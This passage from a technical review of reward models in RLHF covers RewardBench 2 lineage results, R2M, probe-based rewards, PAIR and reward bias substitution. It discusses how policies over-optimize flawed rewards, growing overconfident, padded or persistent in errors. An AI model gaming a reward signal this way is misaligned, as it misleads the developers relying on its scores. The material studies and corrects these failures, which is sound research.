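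The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but helped the policy least. A reward model built on Tulu that scored only 49.8 on the benchmark raised the policy's score to 60.2.

The design largely separates the effect of a reward model's lineage from that of its training data. When the reward models were trained on Tulu data, changing the base model from Tulu to Llama Instruct lowered the result by 3 to 4 points. When they were trained on both Tulu and Skywork data, the same change lowered it by about 5 or 6 points. Keeping the Tulu base model but switching the data from Tulu to Skywork lowered it by only 1 or 2 points. No reward model differed from the policy in both base model and training data.

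The paper attributes the smaller loss to a mismatch in prompts, since PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection. But the two collections also differ in their answers and in size, with 270,000 pairs in Tulu and 80,000 in Skywork. The policy's starting model wrote some of the Tulu answers. An experiment to isolate the effect of prompts would have to control for these other differences.

"Lineage" also has a narrow meaning here. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their post-training. In Eisenstein and colleagues' terms, they share a pretraining run. The experiment excluded reward models with a different tokenizer because PPO is harder to set up with them, so it did not include a truly unrelated reward model.

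### How both results can hold

Eisenstein and colleagues varied how closely the judges were related to one another, while *RewardBench 2* varied how closely the judge was related to the policy. It can be true both that a policy learns faster from a closely related judge and that another closely related judge would miss the resulting flaws.

A reward model related to the policy could produce better results than an unrelated one early in training and worse results later. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to over-optimization, d(α − β log d), illustrates how this could happen. It gives the gain in quality when the policy is at distance d from its starting point. Suppose the related reward model has α = 2 and β = 1, because it ranks the policy's ordinary outputs well but shares its blind spots, and the unrelated one has α = 1.5 and β = 0.6. At d = 2, the gain is 2.6 with the related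 model and 2.2 with the unrelated one. At d = 5, the gains are 2.0 and 2.7.

The best-of-16 results do not fit the first half of this account, though. The judges were choosing among the policy's own ordinary outputs, and the Llama-based judges chose better ones than the Tulu-based judges did. A matching lineage therefore did not make the judge more accurate on those outputs. Matching training data may have helped, since the Tulu-based judge trained only on Skywork did worst.

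Something specific to reinforcement learning may have caused the drop. The spread of the scores is one possible cause. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, so two reward models that rank answers identically can produce different policies. The drop persisted when the researchers weakened the penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325, but this tests only a modest change in scale. PPO's value network, which predicts future reward during training, could also be the cause. Developers often initialize it with the reward model's weights, so a mismatched reward model might also produce a poor value network.

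It would help to run the reverse experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy. If the Llama-based judges did best, that would suggest the relationship between judge and policy matters. If the Tulu-based judges did best again, the Llama-based ones might simply suit PPO poorly. The test should also count flaws such as padding and needless lists, because these can get worse while the benchmark average rises.

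### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, increased sharing on purpose. Their method, R2M, lets the reward model read the policy's internal states as well as its answers:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the system saves the policy's last-layer hidden state at every token.
2. The reward model reads each answer as usual and produces one vector that summarizes it.
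3. A new attention layer uses that vector to pick out relevant information from the policy's hidden states.
4. A weighted average combines the result with the original vector, and the reward head turns the average into a score. The weight on the policy's states grows during training.

The hidden states come from the policy being trained, so they change during training. The reward model's backbone stays frozen, while the new attention layer and the reward head keep learning after each policy update.

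R2M uses no new human labels for this. It uses the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest in each group as the preferred and rejected answers. The loss is a weighted sum of the Bradley–Terry loss on these pairs (70%) and a term that spreads the scores within a group further apart (30%).

All the methods in the table use the same reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, which compares answers within a group. The AlpacaEval columns give win rates adjusted for answer length.

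| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Pythia-2.8B, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed reward model | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Reward model given extra training beforehand | 22.9% | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Reward head keeps learning, without hidden states | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M, new parts left untrained | 17.4% | 25.6% | 51.1% |
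| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. Replacing the hidden states with random noise removed the benefit, so the states contain useful information.

These results are evidence that sharing can help, but they don't establish why. The reward model gained a second network's representation of each answer, and representations from a frozen copy of the policy or an unrelated model might have helped just as much. Huang and colleagues tested neither. They also prove that the largest possible error is smaller with R2M than without it, but this doesn't guarantee that the actual error is smaller.

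The claim that R2M resists over-optimization needs stronger evidence. R2M moved the policy further from its starting point and still gave better final results, which is encouraging. But the paper reports held-out win rates only for finished policies, so readers can't tell whether quality had peaked earlier. The dialogue runs were also short, at 51,200 answers in total.

The choice of labels is a more basic concern. If the reward model gives a flawed answer the highest score in its group, the next update trains it to prefer that answer even more strongly. CORE, the method for video, compares the policy's outputs with real footage, but R2M uses no outside evidence, so it has no direct way to correct an error that the reward model makes consistently.

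### Rewarding a policy with probes on a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted to train Gemma 3 12B to correct its own factual errors. Supervising this takes a lot of work because someone has to look up each claim, so they built the reward from small probes on a language model's internal states.

Gemma first answered questions in fields such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, labeled which claims were false. Probes then learned to predict these labels from Gemma's internal states. During reinforcement learning, the probes flagged doubtful claims, and the policy chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, scored the policy's response. The reward was this score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings for readability and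 relevance.

To compute the reward, the system ran the policy's text through a frozen copy of the starting model, and probes scored the resulting states. The probes were also frozen, so the policy could raise its score only by writing different text. In R2M, by contrast, the same text can receive a new score because the policy's states have changed.

The full system reduced false claims by 58%, according to Gemini. It flagged claims, generated 32 possible responses to each and inserted the best one into the answer. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the policy making fewer errors. Resolving the flagged errors contributed 13 points, and the other 35 came from inserting the responses, which seemed to make the rest of the answer more careful. The untrained model reduced false claims by roughly 31% with the same flagging and inserted responses, so about half of the total benefit did not require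 training the policy.

Several checks were run for side effects. The policy made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become vaguer. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's. The largest drop was on the knowledge test MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%. The share of errors that the policy successfully fixed or retracted kept rising for most of the 360 training steps, so there was no sign of over-optimization in that time.

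Most of these checks depend on Gemini, which labeled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so any false claim that Gemini consistently accepts would go undetected at both steps. Prasad and colleagues audited some of the labels by hand, which helps, but a separate set of human fact-checks would give a more independent estimate.

The experiment provides good evidence that a model's internal states can contain information the model doesn't use in its written judgments. When choosing among 256 responses, the probes produced a success rate nearly 15 points higher than Gemma achieved by grading the same responses in words. Hidden states preserve nearly all of the text anyway, but here a small probe could also use their information about factual accuracy. A judge that shares the policy's representation is therefore not necessarily limited to what the policy can express.

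### Probes that follow the policy's mistakes

Judging a policy from its own hidden states can also give wrong results. In *PAIR*, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model takes many steps, such as calling a series of software tools. They trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether a step was correct, using examples in which all earlier steps were correct.

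They then tested the probes after an earlier step had gone wrong, comparing next steps that continued smoothly from the error with ones that repaired it. Three kinds of hidden-state probe ranked the repairs level with or below the continuations. Used as a reward, such a probe would train the policy to persist in its mistakes. The researchers conclude that hidden states reflect whether a step fits what came before more than whether it is right.

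The network still contained the information needed to recognize a repair. A probe that used only the network's attention patterns, which record how much weight it gives to each part of the text, ranked repairs well above chance. The hidden-state probes had also never been trained on histories with errors, so their failure may come more from missing training data than from the representation itself.

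The PAIR method keeps a frozen hidden-state probe and adds a second probe that uses attention patterns to correct its score. Both probes take their input from the policy as it trains. On ToolBench, a collection of tool-using tasks, policies succeeded 38.8% of the time when rewarded only for the final outcome, 38.4% with a simple hidden-state probe and 45.0% with PAIR. On the smaller GTA benchmark, the corresponding rates were 18.5%, 13.7% and 24.9%.

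Part of PAIR's advantage came from comparing each score with the average for earlier steps. Without this comparison, PAIR reached 41.5% and 23.0%, slightly below the 42.0% and 23.9% achieved with a separate language model as judge. The GTA results varied by 4 to 6 points between runs, so the differences there are uncertain.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

When developers find that a reward model favors something undesirable, such as long answers, they often subtract a penalty for it. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that this can make the policy rely more on another bias, even when the correction works as intended.

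A small example shows how. Suppose that answers vary in length and in how confident they sound, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, so shorter answers tend to sound more confident. The reward is a times length plus b times confidence, and the weight on the KL penalty is 1. If both traits are normally distributed, the formula for π* implies these changes in their averages:

change in length = a − 0.5b

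change in confidence = b − 0.5a

With a = b = 1, average length and average confidence both rise by 0.5. Setting a to zero removes the reward for length, and average length then falls by 0.5. Average confidence now rises by 1, although its own reward has not changed, because the reward for length had been limiting its increase.

The result depends on the starting policy. If length and confidence were uncorrelated, removing the reward for length would leave the change in confidence at 1. If their correlation were +0.5, removing that reward would reduce the change from 1.5 to 1. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this. It constructs four starting policies and applies the same correction to each. The correction succeeds for one, succeeds with a side effect for another, shifts the problem to another trait for a third, and removes too much for the fourth, but every score calculated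 on a fixed set of test answers is the same in all four cases. The paper suggests that this dependence on the starting policy may also help explain the lineage result in *RewardBench 2*.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B against a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They applied a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four training runs for each setting. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

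| Measure | No length penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction worked. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the harm.

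It is less clear whether the reward model contributed by scoring confident answers higher. Expressions of doubt lengthen answers, so a length penalty could remove them even if the reward model did not favour confidence. Shorter answers may also leave less room for the reasoning needed to reach the correct answer. Training with the length penalty alone would separate these explanations. If confidence rose just as much, the reward model would not be needed to explain the increase.

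The researchers also tested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-n selection. One correction cut the average correlation between reward and length on a standard set of prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers. On mathematics problems, all five favored longer answers, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

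The paper recommends testing a correction to a reward model on the outputs of policies trained or selected with the corrected model, and measuring traits other than the one the correction targets. It surveyed 30 published studies of such corrections, and none had reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias. The same test would suit a repair to an inherited blind spot, since a reward model that learns to penalize one flaw may push the policy towards another that it still can't detect.
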